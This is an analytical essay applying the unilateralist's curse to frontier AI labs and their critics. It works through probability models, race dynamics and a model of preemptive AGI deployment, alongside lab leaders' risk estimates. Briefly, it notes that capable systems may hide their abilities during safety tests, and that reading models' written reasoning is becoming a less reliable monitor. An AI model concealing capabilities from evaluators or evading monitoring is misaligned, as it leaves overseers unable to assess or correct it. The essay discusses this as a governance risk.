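# Who is the unilateral actor when AI labs race and critics intervene?

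## What is the unilateralist's curse, and why does it matter who the unilateral actor is?

The unilateralist's curse is a bias that arises in groups where any one member can decide a matter for everyone. Even if each member judges the matter as well as they can, some judge it too favourably, and whoever judges it most favourably goes ahead. A harmful step is therefore more likely than if one typical member decided, and each new member with the power to act makes it more likely. The restraint argument, which people draw from this, is that nobody should take a drastic step alone when informed peers disagree.

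Critics tell an AI laboratory that is about to deploy a powerful system not to impose the risk on everyone based on its own estimate. The laboratory says much the same to critics who are about to blockade its offices. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes the critics' worry as one about legitimacy, because past a certain stage of development a private company is making decisions that could affect all of humanity. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports the laboratories' objection from inside the industry, that a laboratory that slows down may lose its lead to a rival.

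Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. General-purpose systems can do many different tasks, such as writing, coding or translating, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025) on its page for the *International AI safety report 2025*. Deployment means putting such a system to use, whether inside the laboratory that built it, as a hosted service for customers, or by releasing its weights, the learned numbers that let other people run a copy. An intervention here means any act meant to stop or delay a developer, from a public letter to a blockade. This definition is for convenience and doesn't settle who is disturbing whom. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026), by contrast, calls each new technology deployment an intervention into a coupled system.

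### The model

Three Oxford researchers introduced the idea in a working paper, *The Unilateralist’s Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), and published a revised version as *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016). In one of their hypothetical cases, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne strain of the virus. Publishing the discovery might help people prepare defences, but it might also help somebody build a weapon. Most of the group think publishing is too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and the details soon spread everywhere. In a real case they cite, Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859, believing that a few could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same and had not, but their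 restraint made no difference once Austin acted.

Suppose that *N* agents can each undertake an initiative whose true value to the common good is *V*. Each agent sees only *V* plus a random error, independent of the other agents' errors, and acts if this estimate is above zero. *F*(*x*) is the probability that an error falls below *x*.

Now take a harmful initiative, so that *V* is negative. An agent rightly holds back if the error is too small to push the estimate above zero, which means smaller than −*V*, and this happens with probability *F*(−*V*). Since the errors are independent, all *N* agents hold back with probability *F*(−*V*)^*N*. Hence:

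P(someone acts) = 1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*

Suppose the errors follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) and *V* = −1, so that the harm is as large as the typical error. *F*(1) is about 0.841, so one agent deciding alone makes the mistake 15.9% of the time. The chance that at least one agent makes it rises to 29.2% with two agents, 49.9% with four, 57.8% with five, and 82.2% with ten. (The published paper describes four agents as passing 50%, but the exact figure is slightly lower.) The risk rises because more agents have a chance to make the mistake, even though each is no more careless than the lone agent.

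If an initiative is good (*V* = +1), by contrast, the group misses it only when all five agents are too pessimistic at once, which has a probability of about 1 in 10,000. So a group of this kind hardly ever passes up a good initiative, but it carries out a great many bad ones.

How harmful the initiative is also matters, but only relative to the error in the agents' estimates. With five agents, somebody undertakes a slightly harmful initiative (*V* = −0.1) about 95% of the time and a very harmful one (*V* = −2) about 11% of the time. But *V* is measured in units of the spread of the estimates, so even an enormous harm can be small in these units when informed people disagree widely. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, similarly argues that the curse is worse for small chances of extreme harm, because people have little data and rely on models that diverge.

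Bostrom and colleagues prove in a note to the working paper that the probability of a mistaken act approaches 1 as *N* grows, unless errors have a maximum size and the initiative is so bad that even the largest error could not make it look good.

### The kinship with auctions

The unilateralist's curse takes its name from the winner's curse, which three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield described in 1971. Oil companies were bidding for the right to drill on tracts whose contents nobody knew. According to a book excerpt in Fortune (2025), the engineers noticed that they won the auctions where their own geologists had been especially hopeful, and so they were usually disappointed by the oil they found. Thaler (1988) recommends demonstrating the effect by auctioning a jar of coins to a class. Very likely, the average bid will be below the value of the coins and the winning bid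 above it.

In both settings the outcome depends on the highest estimate, and the highest of many estimates tends to be too high even when the average is accurate. But a bidder wants a bargain for the firm, while the agents in the Oxford model all want what is best for everyone. The winner's curse also mainly hurts the winner, whereas a unilateral action can affect everyone, as Austin's rabbits affected the whole country when they multiplied.

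### What the model takes for granted

Every agent in the model of the unilateralist's curse acts for the common good, so the surprising result is that harm can occur without greed or malice. Real actors have other motives too. AI companies have revenue to think about, and critics have causes and reputations. If a company deploys a system that it knows to be bad for the public because the system is profitable, it does a familiar kind of harm to third parties, and consulting well-meaning peers will not solve that problem. Not every race is an instance of the curse either, because the curse requires agents to disagree about what would be best. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes the present contest as one between companies that each wish, or claim to wish, to slow down but cannot, because the others would overtake them. Companies in that position agree about what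 would be best but fail to coordinate on it.

The next assumption, that the agents' errors are independent, is a strong one. If all five agents shared exactly the same error, they would behave like one agent, and the risk at *V* = −1 would drop from 57.8% to 15.9%. Real groups lie somewhere between these cases. Researchers at rival laboratories read much of the same work, which should make their errors more alike. Shared errors reduce the risk but also weaken the remedies, because polling colleagues helps little if they are all wrong for the same reason. The model also assumes that agents are as likely to underestimate an act's value as to overestimate it. A general bias towards optimism would make harmful acts more common, though that would be a separate problem from the curse.

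Finally, the model assumes that the value of the initiative does not depend on who undertakes it. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, a post that applies the model to campaigners for the welfare of AI systems, doubts that this holds in practice. A campaigner who misjudges whether to act will probably also act clumsily, and so do more damage than the model implies. A laboratory could also dispute the assumption to its own advantage, by arguing that a system is safer in its hands than in a competitor's. If that is true, the laboratory and its competitor are considering different initiatives, and the simple formula no longer describes them.

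### The spoiler case

In the spoiler case, one agent is enough to prevent an outcome rather than cause it. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a story from Norse mythology. Hel, the goddess of the underworld, promised to release the god Baldr if everything in the world would weep for him. Everything did except the giantess Þökk, so Hel kept Baldr. Their modern example is the United Nations Security Council, where any one of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Some vetoes express national interest, but some may come from an honest but mistaken belief that the resolution would do harm.

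The algebra is the same with the sign reversed. If an initiative is good (*V* = +1) and any of five agents can block it, somebody wrongly does so 57.8% of the time. The post on digital minds treats the two cases as ends of a spectrum, and the model makes it easy to fill in the middle. With five agents and the same errors as before, the chances depend as follows on how many of them must favour an initiative before it goes ahead:

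| Agents who must be in favour | A harmful initiative (*V* = −1) goes ahead | A good initiative (*V* = +1) fails |
|---|---|---|
| One (anyone can act) | 57.8% | 0.01% |
| Two | 18.1% | 0.3% |
| Three (a majority) | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Four | 0.3% | 18.1% |
| Five (anyone can block) | 0.01% | 57.8% |

Giving everyone a veto therefore protects very well against harmful initiatives but makes good ones very hard to carry out. Which end of the table is worse depends on how common and how serious the two mistakes are, which the model does not specify. The table also applies only when all five agents have the same kind of power. A dispute in which some parties can launch and others can block needs a separate calculation.

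### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues describe a unilateralist situation as one in which each member of a group can undertake or spoil an initiative regardless of what the others think. For agents in that situation who act out of concern for the common good, they propose the principle of conformity: "reduce your likelihood of unilaterally undertaking or spoiling the initiative" to the level that one would expect beforehand to remove the bias. The principle applies to both undertaking and spoiling, but it does not ban either, so an agent who has allowed for the curse and still finds the case overwhelming may go ahead.

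They describe three ways to comply. The simplest is to share information and reasoning before anyone acts. In the post on digital minds, ten organisations each judge a hard question correctly 90% of the time, which leaves a 65% chance that at least one gets it wrong and goes ahead. If checking one another's reasoning cut each organisation's error rate from 10% to 3%, that chance would fall to about 26%. But the parties may not know who the others are, and sometimes, as with the HIV strain, sharing the information is itself the disputed act. People may also still disagree when they all have the same information.

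An agent who cannot consult anyone can still correct the estimate by assuming that their decision will matter. A decision to publish matters only if everyone else has held back, and the others' silence is evidence against publishing. Suppose three scientists, each right 75% of the time, start out thinking publication equally likely to be good or bad. One gets a favourable impression. If the other two have stayed silent because their impressions were unfavourable, the chance that publication is good is only 25%.

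In the Oxford model, this correction is a threshold. If the values of initiatives are normally distributed around zero, with the same spread as the errors, an agent deciding alone should act on any estimate above 0. With two agents, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and with four, above roughly 1. Four agents using this higher threshold undertake a harmful initiative at *V* = −1 about 9% of the time, compared with 49.9% for naive agents, who use a threshold of 0. But they also miss a good initiative at *V* = +1 about 6% of the time, which naive agents almost never do.

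*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a reply in the form of a blog post, goes further and argues that the headline result holds only for agents who act naively on their own impressions. But if everyone follows the reasoning about silence and stays quiet regardless of their impression, silence stops being evidence, and each scientist is back to trusting a private impression. In the post's stable solution, each agent acts on a favourable impression only some of the time, at random. For fifteen agents who are each right 75% of the time and weigh both mistakes equally, the rate is about 15%. Somebody then publishes the harmful paper in about 43% of cases, compared with 99% for naive agents, while a majority vote errs in under 2%. Rationality without communication therefore reduces the curse considerably but does not remove it.

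The third way is for agents to keep their own beliefs but defer in how they act, which Bostrom and colleagues summarize as "Comply in action, defy in thought." Even an arbitrary rule would help. If only the tallest of the five agents may decide, the risk at *V* = −1 falls back to 15.9%, the same as for a single judge. Under more sensible rules, agents would follow existing laws and customs where these restrain lone action, hold a majority vote and abide by it, or, where no vote is possible, act only if they believe a majority would approve. In a precedent from science, American microbiologists agreed in 1974 to suspend research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together, and the moratorium held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975 produced guidelines. Anyone applying a rule of this kind must decide who gets a vote, which the model does not specify.

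### Does the advice carry over to AI?

There is fairly good evidence that people behave like the agents in the model. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments, including games played by laypeople and scenarios put to elected policymakers, doctors, lawyers and AI researchers. Participants often imposed an outcome on the group when it looked only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might know more. But people also dislike being solely responsible for a bad result, so participants sometimes declined to act even when acting looked right. This reluctance was usually the weaker tendency, but it reduced the excess of unilateral action when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

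That exception may matter here, because few organisations can build the most advanced systems. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) refers to a small number of firms. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found at least 12 companies with published frameworks for testing their models and limiting the risks. With *V* = −1, the formula above gives a 40% chance that at least one of three independent developers goes wrong, and an 87% chance for twelve. These figures show how the risk scales but are not a forecast, since nobody knows *V* for any actual system. The frameworks probably do little about the curse, because each company writes its own rules and the most permissive company decides. Bostrom and colleagues observe that deferring to national law can recreate the problem between nations in the same way.

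The main objection to the idea is that much of what people now regard as progress began with dissidents whose contemporaries disapproved. Bostrom and his co-authors concede this, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds its case on their concession. They themselves give the awkward example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most people with the same access presumably thought he should not. They answer that successes may be more memorable than failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independence. They accept that, by the second answer, following the principle would make things worse where people are still too deferential.

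Armstrong argues that the curse deserves attention when no later safeguards exist to catch a bad individual decision. In his view, a chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the danger. He names future AI as a case that combines extreme risks, weak regulation and new technology. He directs his advice at large technology companies in particular, but allows that a company may still go ahead after taking the curse into account.

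His argument does not exempt the people who want to stop those companies, so it matters who the unilateral actor is. Identifying that actor requires a baseline, meaning the state of affairs that counts as nothing having been done, and that is missing here. A simulation on Modeling Commons has one. A group faces two boxes, one of which holds a reward. The group opens box A unless a member chooses to impose box B, and one such choice binds everyone. Players know who is imposing because the rules make box A the default.

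No rulebook sets a baseline for frontier AI. If the baseline is a world without the new system, the laboratory that deploys it imposes box B. If the baseline is development continuing as planned, the critic who halts it imposes box B. If the initiative is a joint pause that requires every developer to take part, the one laboratory that keeps building is in the position of Þökk. The principle of conformity calls for caution from a different party in each case.

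## Why do critics say the developer is the unilateral actor?

Critics of the laboratories usually take the world without the new system as their baseline, so they see the developer as the one acting alone. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 with a post accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

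Gambling with other people's lives would be wrong with or without the unilateralist's curse. The curse adds the claim that somebody will gamble too early even if every laboratory is conscientious.

### The argument

1. Several laboratories can each build and deploy a frontier system, and none of them needs the others' agreement.
2. If a system turns out to be dangerous, the harm reaches people everywhere, including those at laboratories that held back.
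3. The laboratories judge the danger with some error, so their judgements differ.
4. A laboratory deploys when its own judgement favours deployment, whatever the others have concluded.

The most optimistic laboratory therefore sets the level of risk for everyone, and it is probably too optimistic. Bostrom and colleagues describe a hypothetical case with the same structure, in which any of twenty nations could cool the planet by releasing sulphate aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, one goes ahead, and the temperature falls by almost one degree for all of them.

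The same reasoning applies to timing. Suppose five laboratories each wait to release a certain kind of system until the date they think it will be safe enough. Their estimates of the right date are independent and correct on average, with a standard deviation of one year. The earliest release then comes about 14 months too soon on average. With two laboratories it would come about 7 months too soon, and with ten about 18.

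There is good reason to expect large errors, because the tests that laboratories run before release cannot cover every situation a system will meet, and a capable system may hide its abilities during a test. The mathematician Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, argues on these grounds that current testing will fail once systems are powerful enough for testing to matter. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), reports in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI can rely less and less on reading the reasoning its models write out, which is one of the ways it monitors them.

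A laboratory can also speed up without anyone else's agreement. Six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, but *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* points out that it commits them to controls and audits without limiting how fast they develop. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explicitly applies the unilateralist's curse to developers who each believe that only they can be trusted to win the race.

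### More draws

A related argument applies even if the laboratories agree. Some of the AI systems that somebody might build are useful, a few are fatal, and nobody can reliably tell them apart beforehand, so every independent project adds to the risk. If each project has a 5% chance of disaster, independent of the others, the chance of at least one disaster is 14% with three projects and 23% with five.

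The arithmetic resembles the formula for the curse, but the cause is different. In the Oxford model, the laboratories disagree about a single initiative, and none would make a mistake if they all knew its true value. In the urn version, the total risk grows with every draw even if they all know that each project carries a 5% risk. Pooling evidence would therefore help only if it led to fewer or safer draws. A single company that releases five systems also draws as often as five companies that release one each.

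Theft follows the same pattern, because a thief who wants the weights of a frontier model only has to succeed once. A thief with a one-in-three chance of breaking into each of three laboratories has about a 70% chance of breaking into at least one.

People who favour having several laboratories reply that more laboratories also mean more chances of a good result. One laboratory might find a reliable safety method and share it, or show convincingly that standard training produces dangerous systems, and the others would then change course. Safe systems might also help contain a dangerous one. Critics answer that attack is easier than defence, so a safe system that arrives three months earlier gives little protection, and that companies are reluctant to give valuable methods to competitors. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wants several efforts for a different reason. In TechRadar's *'We can't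 get it back'*, he names two ways AI could go badly wrong: humans lose control of it, or one person, company or country becomes far too powerful. He thinks competing efforts are "much better for the world".

The case for extra projects depends on whether others could contain one failure. If they could, extra projects might be worth their risk because each is another chance at a success that helps everyone. But if a single failure cannot be undone, later successes cannot make up for it, and the number of projects becomes the main concern.

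### What risk is tolerable, and who has consented?

Häggström begins with a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing all four people in the car. He thinks Altman, who was about to release GPT-5 in August 2025, had a stronger duty than the driver to hold back, because nobody knew the probability of disaster, billions of lives were at stake, and Altman, unlike the driver, had not asked the people he was putting at risk.

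Häggström would accept some risk. He discusses what the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls a Faust parameter, the highest probability of human extinction a person would accept in exchange for continued AI development. Aaronson's is 2%, partly because he hopes AI would protect humanity from other dangers. Häggström declines to give his own number, but puts it far above 10⁻³⁰ and far below the current risk, which he judges to be well into double-digit percentages.

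He also considers a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, or 8,000 expected deaths. He takes that figure seriously but doesn't treat it as decisive, because philosophers still disagree about how to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses.

Even a fixed limit is easy to misuse. If a 2% risk of extinction were acceptable for GPT-5, it would presumably be acceptable for GPT-6 and every rival's releases too. Häggström warns that after a few dozen releases, humanity would more likely be extinct than alive. With an independent 2% risk each time, that point comes at the thirty-fifth release.

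The weak point in his case is the double-digit risk estimate, which he offers as a judgement without deriving it. The estimate also covers the present course of AI development as a whole, so the risk from one release could be much smaller. He accepts that people may contest the estimate, but his argument that developers should have to show the risk is small before deployment does not depend on it.

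Häggström finds that the medical rule of informed consent, which gives each patient the right to refuse, does not transfer to technology. If everyone on Earth had that right over a technology, nobody could carry out any large project, but under any weaker rule some people would bear risks they had refused. In the Oxford model's terms, a universal right of refusal is the spoiler case with eight billion agents. Häggström therefore asks for collective consent through democratic elections, with AI risk at the centre of the campaigns and a well-informed electorate. He thinks neither condition holds at present.

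This objection is separate from the unilateralist's curse. If every lab estimated the risk perfectly, none would deploy by mistake, but the public still would not have agreed to the remaining risk.

### What the leaders themselves estimate

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, put the risk of catastrophe at 10% to 25% in 2023. On 17 September 2025 he gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). In June 2025, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, had put the chance of AI destroying the world as high as 20%. In the same article, Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google, gave no number but said that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high". He added that humanity would be more likely to rally against the risk as it rose.

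In July 2026, Altman would not estimate the chance of AI wiping out humanity, according to TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026). But in an interview recorded on 11 September, he said it was unacceptable to take a 10% chance of killing everyone by the end of the decade, according to OKDIARIO's *Sam Altman, CEO de OpenAI (41 años)*. He added that OpenAI had not taken such a risk and would not, according to Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat*. His colleague Morgan Dwyer went further before the New York City Council on 5 October 2026. Asked about a 1%, 10% or 20% chance of catastrophe, Dwyer said none was "remotely acceptable", according to The Indian Express's *NYC Council hearing on AI risks*.

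Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs, is at the other extreme. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports his view that any figure is a wild guess and that such an outcome is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

Senior researchers' estimates also vary. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (work on making AI systems pursue what people intend) at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10% in September 2026, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). In a series of video interviews, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, and Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, said about half. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that safety staff are over-represented among those interviewed. It also cites a wider survey from December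 2024, in which the median estimate for extinction or permanent severe harm to humanity was 10% and the mean was 18%, though only about a tenth of those invited replied.

Some of these numbers concern extinction and others any very bad outcome, and they cover different time spans. They still show that informed people disagree widely, which the argument requires.

They also show that critics are more accurate when they say the risk is set by the laboratory that most favours going ahead, rather than by the least worried one. Amodei has given one of the highest figures of any laboratory leader, and his company is still building frontier systems. A very worried laboratory can still think that its own participation does good, because its estimate of *V* includes the benefits and what would happen if it held back, as well as the danger.

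The figures are also awkward for OpenAI. Altman calls a 10% risk by the end of the decade unacceptable, while Hubinger, who works at a rival laboratory, puts the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. The periods differ, but a company that took the principle of conformity seriously would have to count Hubinger's estimate as evidence when making its own.

### Do the laboratories make the same mistakes?

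The 57.8% risk for five agents at *V* = −1 assumes independent errors, which is doubtful for laboratories that recruit from the same small group of people. Coxon and Irving each worked at two of the leading ones. Häggström also describes a shared history in which OpenAI grew partly out of distrust of DeepMind, and Anthropic and xAI out of distrust of OpenAI. Still, people who founded new companies because they disagreed with their old ones evidently do not share every judgement.

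Bostrom and colleagues mention in a note that real agents will have overlapping information, but they leave this out of their main figures. It is easy to add by splitting each laboratory's error into a part that all five share and a private part, while keeping the total spread unchanged. The correlation between any two laboratories' errors is then the shared fraction of the variance.

| Correlation between errors | At least one of five wrongly goes ahead (*V* = −1) | How early the first of five release dates falls, on average |
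|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.8% | 14 months |
| 0.5 | 41.4% | 10 months |
| 0.8 | 30.5% | 6 months |
| 1 | 15.9% | 0 months |

As the laboratories' errors become more correlated, the risk falls fairly slowly until the correlation is almost complete. At a correlation of 0.5, the five laboratories are about as dangerous as three independent ones, and at 0.8, about as dangerous as two. The argument is weaker for real laboratories than for the model's agents, but it still holds unless the laboratories' errors are almost identical.

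When errors are independent, some of the five laboratories will usually see the danger and can warn the rest, but when all five share an error, no laboratory is left to object. Correlation also lowers the risk in the urn argument, from 23% back to 5%, if all five systems come from the same methods and so are either all safe or all fatal.

The shared error may well lean towards optimism. Bostrom and colleagues note that people who judge an initiative harmful may never develop the means to carry it out, so those who can act are not a representative sample. Suppose every laboratory overestimates *V* by half a standard deviation, on top of its random error. A single laboratory then goes wrong 31% of the time, and at least one of five independent laboratories does so 84% of the time. Critics could fairly complain about this, though their complaint would partly be about who founds AI companies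 rather than how many there are.

### Motives

The model of the unilateralist's curse assumes that agents want only the common good. Häggström thinks the companies have mixed motives: they think somebody else would do it anyway, they believe their own company should get there first, they are confident they can handle the problem, and they respond to market incentives. The belief in their own company and the confidence are judgements that may be too favourable, so the curse can arise from them. Market incentives are not judgements about the common good, so the model does not cover them.

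The public evidence on motives is mixed. Altman says he would be willing to tell investors that OpenAI had made a decision "extremely against your financial interest". But Axios reports that Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member, points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits.

Self-interested laboratories could do a great deal of damage even if none of them misjudged the danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models three laboratories that choose how much computing power to spend on making AI more capable. They agree about the danger, and a catastrophe would destroy what each of them has at stake. In the main scenario, they still race at a speed that gives a 75% chance of catastrophe, compared with 4.1% under a common rule chosen to maximize their joint payoff. The 75% is an assumption taken from a published scenario,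 so the important result is the gap between the two figures.

Two forces create that gap. Each laboratory wants the commercial prize for arriving early, and each counts only its own share of the danger that its speed adds. The prize explains an average of 65% of the gap, or 44% if the full-speed risk is 25%. These figures are averages because the prize's share depends on which force is removed first. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* uses a different model, in which all firms race to build artificial general intelligence once their number passes a critical level, even though achieving it has negative expected value for them.

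The critics' conclusion that companies deploy too early therefore still holds when a company has mixed motives, and may even be stronger. But to the extent that profit drives the decision, the problem is no longer the unilateralist's curse, and the company needs different incentives or a rule that also binds its competitors.

### Facts or values?

The model also assumes that *V* has one true value, which everyone is trying to estimate. Some disputes about AI don't fit that assumption. Aaronson and Häggström could agree on the probability of extinction and still disagree about whether to continue, because Aaronson accepts a 2% risk and Häggström might not.

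The expected loss depends even more on whose lives one counts. Häggström's figure of 8,000 expected deaths from a one-in-a-million risk includes only people now alive. Adding the 10¹⁶ people who might live on Earth in future, an estimate he takes from Bostrom, raises the expected loss to 10 billion lives. Someone who cares only about the living, and expects AI to cure diseases that would otherwise kill them, might rationally accept a risk that would horrify someone who counts future generations.

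Altman's public remarks involve such values. He has said that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI and people's freedom to use it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on AI's future*. A critic could accept all his forecasts and still reject this trade-off.

If a disagreement is purely about values, the most favourable view need not be an overestimate, and averaging the views of more laboratories does not bring anyone closer to the truth. The curse then does not apply, but critics can still ask, as Häggström does, why one company's values should decide for everyone without their consent. Critics who find that question more compelling than the statistics can rest their case on it, but they should not present it as a result of the model. Most disputes about deployment probably involve both facts and values, and the curse applies to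 the factual part.

### What would a laboratory do if it accepted the argument?

The laboratory would raise its threshold for action, from 0 to roughly 1 in the Oxford model when four agents could act. Before deploying, it would ask whether it would still favour the release if it learned that no other agent had estimated the release's value as highly.

In the example about release dates, if each of the five laboratories added 14 months to the date it thought right, the earliest release would come at the right time on average. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, adding about 10 months would be enough, and with a correlation of 0.8, about 6 months. A laboratory that suspected a general bias towards optimism would need to add more.

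The laboratory would also look for judges who do not share its errors, from outside the circle that staffs AI laboratories. It would compare evidence with its rivals. Altman expects the leading companies to meet on common safety measures, though he has warned that slowing down must not look like collusion. The higher threshold would have to apply before internal use as well as before public release, because testing a system already means using it inside the company. The laboratory would also budget risk across releases. A total risk of 2% spread evenly over 35 releases leaves less than 0.06% for each.

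OpenAI has taken some steps in this direction. According to OKDIARIO, Altman says the company has paused training of its most powerful models until it can make a case that continuing is safe. Pachocki writes that it will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". But OpenAI still decides when the case is good enough, so its errors still determine the outcome. Pachocki also wants widely mandated safety standards that outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce, which would give part of the judgement to people outside OpenAI.

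Raising the threshold at one laboratory would not help much in this model. If one of the five added 14 months and the other four changed nothing, the earliest release would still come more than 12 months too soon.

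## Does it matter that a rival would go ahead anyway?

If one laboratory's restraint hardly changes when the first dangerous system arrives, the laboratory can answer its critics that a competitor would build the system anyway. It can use this argument to excuse deployment, because a release does little harm if a rival would soon have released something just as dangerous. It can also use the argument to reject a unilateral pause (a halt by one developer while its competitors continue), because pausing might give the lead to somebody less careful.

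The excuse that a rival would go ahead anyway is hard to reconcile with the objection that pausing would be dangerous. If a laboratory makes so little difference that its releases do no harm, the world should lose nothing when it stops. If stopping would be dangerous because the laboratory is more careful than its rivals, then its choices matter and it has to answer for what it releases. A laboratory can hold both views only if it believes that its systems are dangerous, but less dangerous than the ones that would replace them.

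The belief that a rival would go ahead anyway contradicts the Oxford model, in which an initiative has the same value whoever undertakes it and nothing happens if everyone holds back. A laboratory that expects a rival to go ahead compares its own deployment with the rival's, rather than with a world without the system. Each laboratory is then estimating how much better or worse it is than its competitors, instead of all of them estimating a single number *V*.

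Laboratories can still fall into something like the unilateralist's curse. Suppose five laboratories are equally safe, and each independently has a 50% chance of overestimating its safety relative to the others. The chance that at least one wrongly thinks itself safer is about 97%.

### The suicide region

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by the finance researcher David Tan, models two players who reason this way while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Tan mainly has the United States and China in mind. The game ends when one player deploys, which makes that player the leader and the other the follower.

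Let *A* be the economic value of the AGI and *I* the cost of building it. The system is safe with probability *π*. If it is not, each player suffers a loss *D*. The follower gets a share *S* of the value if all goes well. The payoffs are then:

Leader: (1 − *S*)*πA* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

Follower: *SπA* − (1 − *π*)*D*

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − *π*)*D*, appears in both lines because a disaster harms the winner and the loser alike, so it cancels out when a player compares leading with following. If the winner takes everything (*S* = 0), a player prefers to lead whenever *A* exceeds *I*/*π*, however bad the disaster would be.

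Leading can be better than following even when the leader expects to lose overall. The leader expects to gain only if *A* exceeds (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*. If *A* is below this value but high enough to make leading better than following, players deploy even though they expect to lose by it. Tan calls this range the suicide region. Someone who cared about both players would wait until *A* was larger still, because together they would lose 2*D* in a disaster. Waiting would also make the system safer, since in the model *π* rises with the time spent on safety research.

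Now suppose a player thinks its own system is safe with probability *π*ₛ and its rival's with a lower probability *π*ᵣ. With *S* = 0, the advantage of leading becomes *π*ₛ*A* − *I* + *D*(*π*ₛ − *π*ᵣ). Tan calls the last term the saviour premium. It grows with *D*, so the worse the disaster would be, the smaller the prize this player needs to move first.

The table uses invented numbers to show the effect. Building the system costs 1, and the player's system has an 80% chance of being safe. In the third column, the player believes its rival's system has only a 75% chance of being safe.

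| Loss to each player (*D*) | Prize above which equally safe players move first | Prize above which a player who feels safer moves first | Prize above which the leader expects to gain | Prize above which the two players together gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.25 | 0.94 | 2.50 | 3.75 |
| 10 | 1.25 | 0.63 | 3.75 | 6.25 |
| 20 | 1.25 | 0 | 6.25 | 11.25 |

In the bottom row, the player who feels safer is willing to deploy even without a prize. If it deploys, it loses 1 for certain and has a 20% chance of losing 20, for an expected loss of 5. If it lets the rival deploy, it has a 25% chance of losing 20, which is also an expected loss of 5. If the disaster were any worse, this player would prefer to deploy even without a prize.

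These results depend heavily on the assumption that the rival will certainly deploy if the player waits. If the rival instead deploys with probability *q*, and otherwise nothing happens, the threshold for moving first becomes (*I* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *π*)*D*)/*π* for equally safe players. With *D* = 20, the threshold is 1.25 if the rival is certain to deploy, 1.75 if *q* is 90%, 3.75 at 50% and 6.25 at zero. In Tan's description of nuclear deterrence, which is much like the case where *q* is zero, a side that doesn't strike first survives, so it has more reason to hold back when war would be more destructive.

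When a player thinks it is safer than its rival, a larger disaster lowers the player's threshold only if the rival's risk, multiplied by the chance that the rival deploys, is greater than the player's own risk. If the rival's risk is 25% and the player's is 20%, the player must be more than 80% sure that the rival would deploy for the threshold to fall.

The game also ends with the first deployment, because Tan assumes that the winner will dominate everybody else. Frontier laboratories currently release one system after another, and no release has stopped the others. If the careful player and its rival both deploy, the world runs both risks, which combine to 40% if they are independent, compared with 25% if the careful player stays out. A laboratory that defends deployment by saying a rival would go ahead anyway therefore needs to show that its system would replace the rival's, which is much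 harder than showing that it would come first.

### Is this the unilateralist's curse?

Tan says that the saviour premium formalizes the unilateralist's curse, but the curse describes only part of his model. In the Oxford model, harm comes from errors of judgement and becomes more likely as the number of agents grows. But two equally safe players in Tan's model could know *A*, *D* and *π* exactly and still deploy at a loss, because each wants the prize and neither can prevent the disaster by waiting.

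The saviour premium is closer to the curse, since it rests on a player's opinion of itself. Tan takes that opinion as given, whether or not it is true. If one player really is safer and its rival would deploy, moving first reduces the danger and nobody has made a mistake. But if each player thinks itself the safer one, at least one is wrong. If the mistaken player moves first, its overly favourable judgement decides the matter for everyone, as in the curse.

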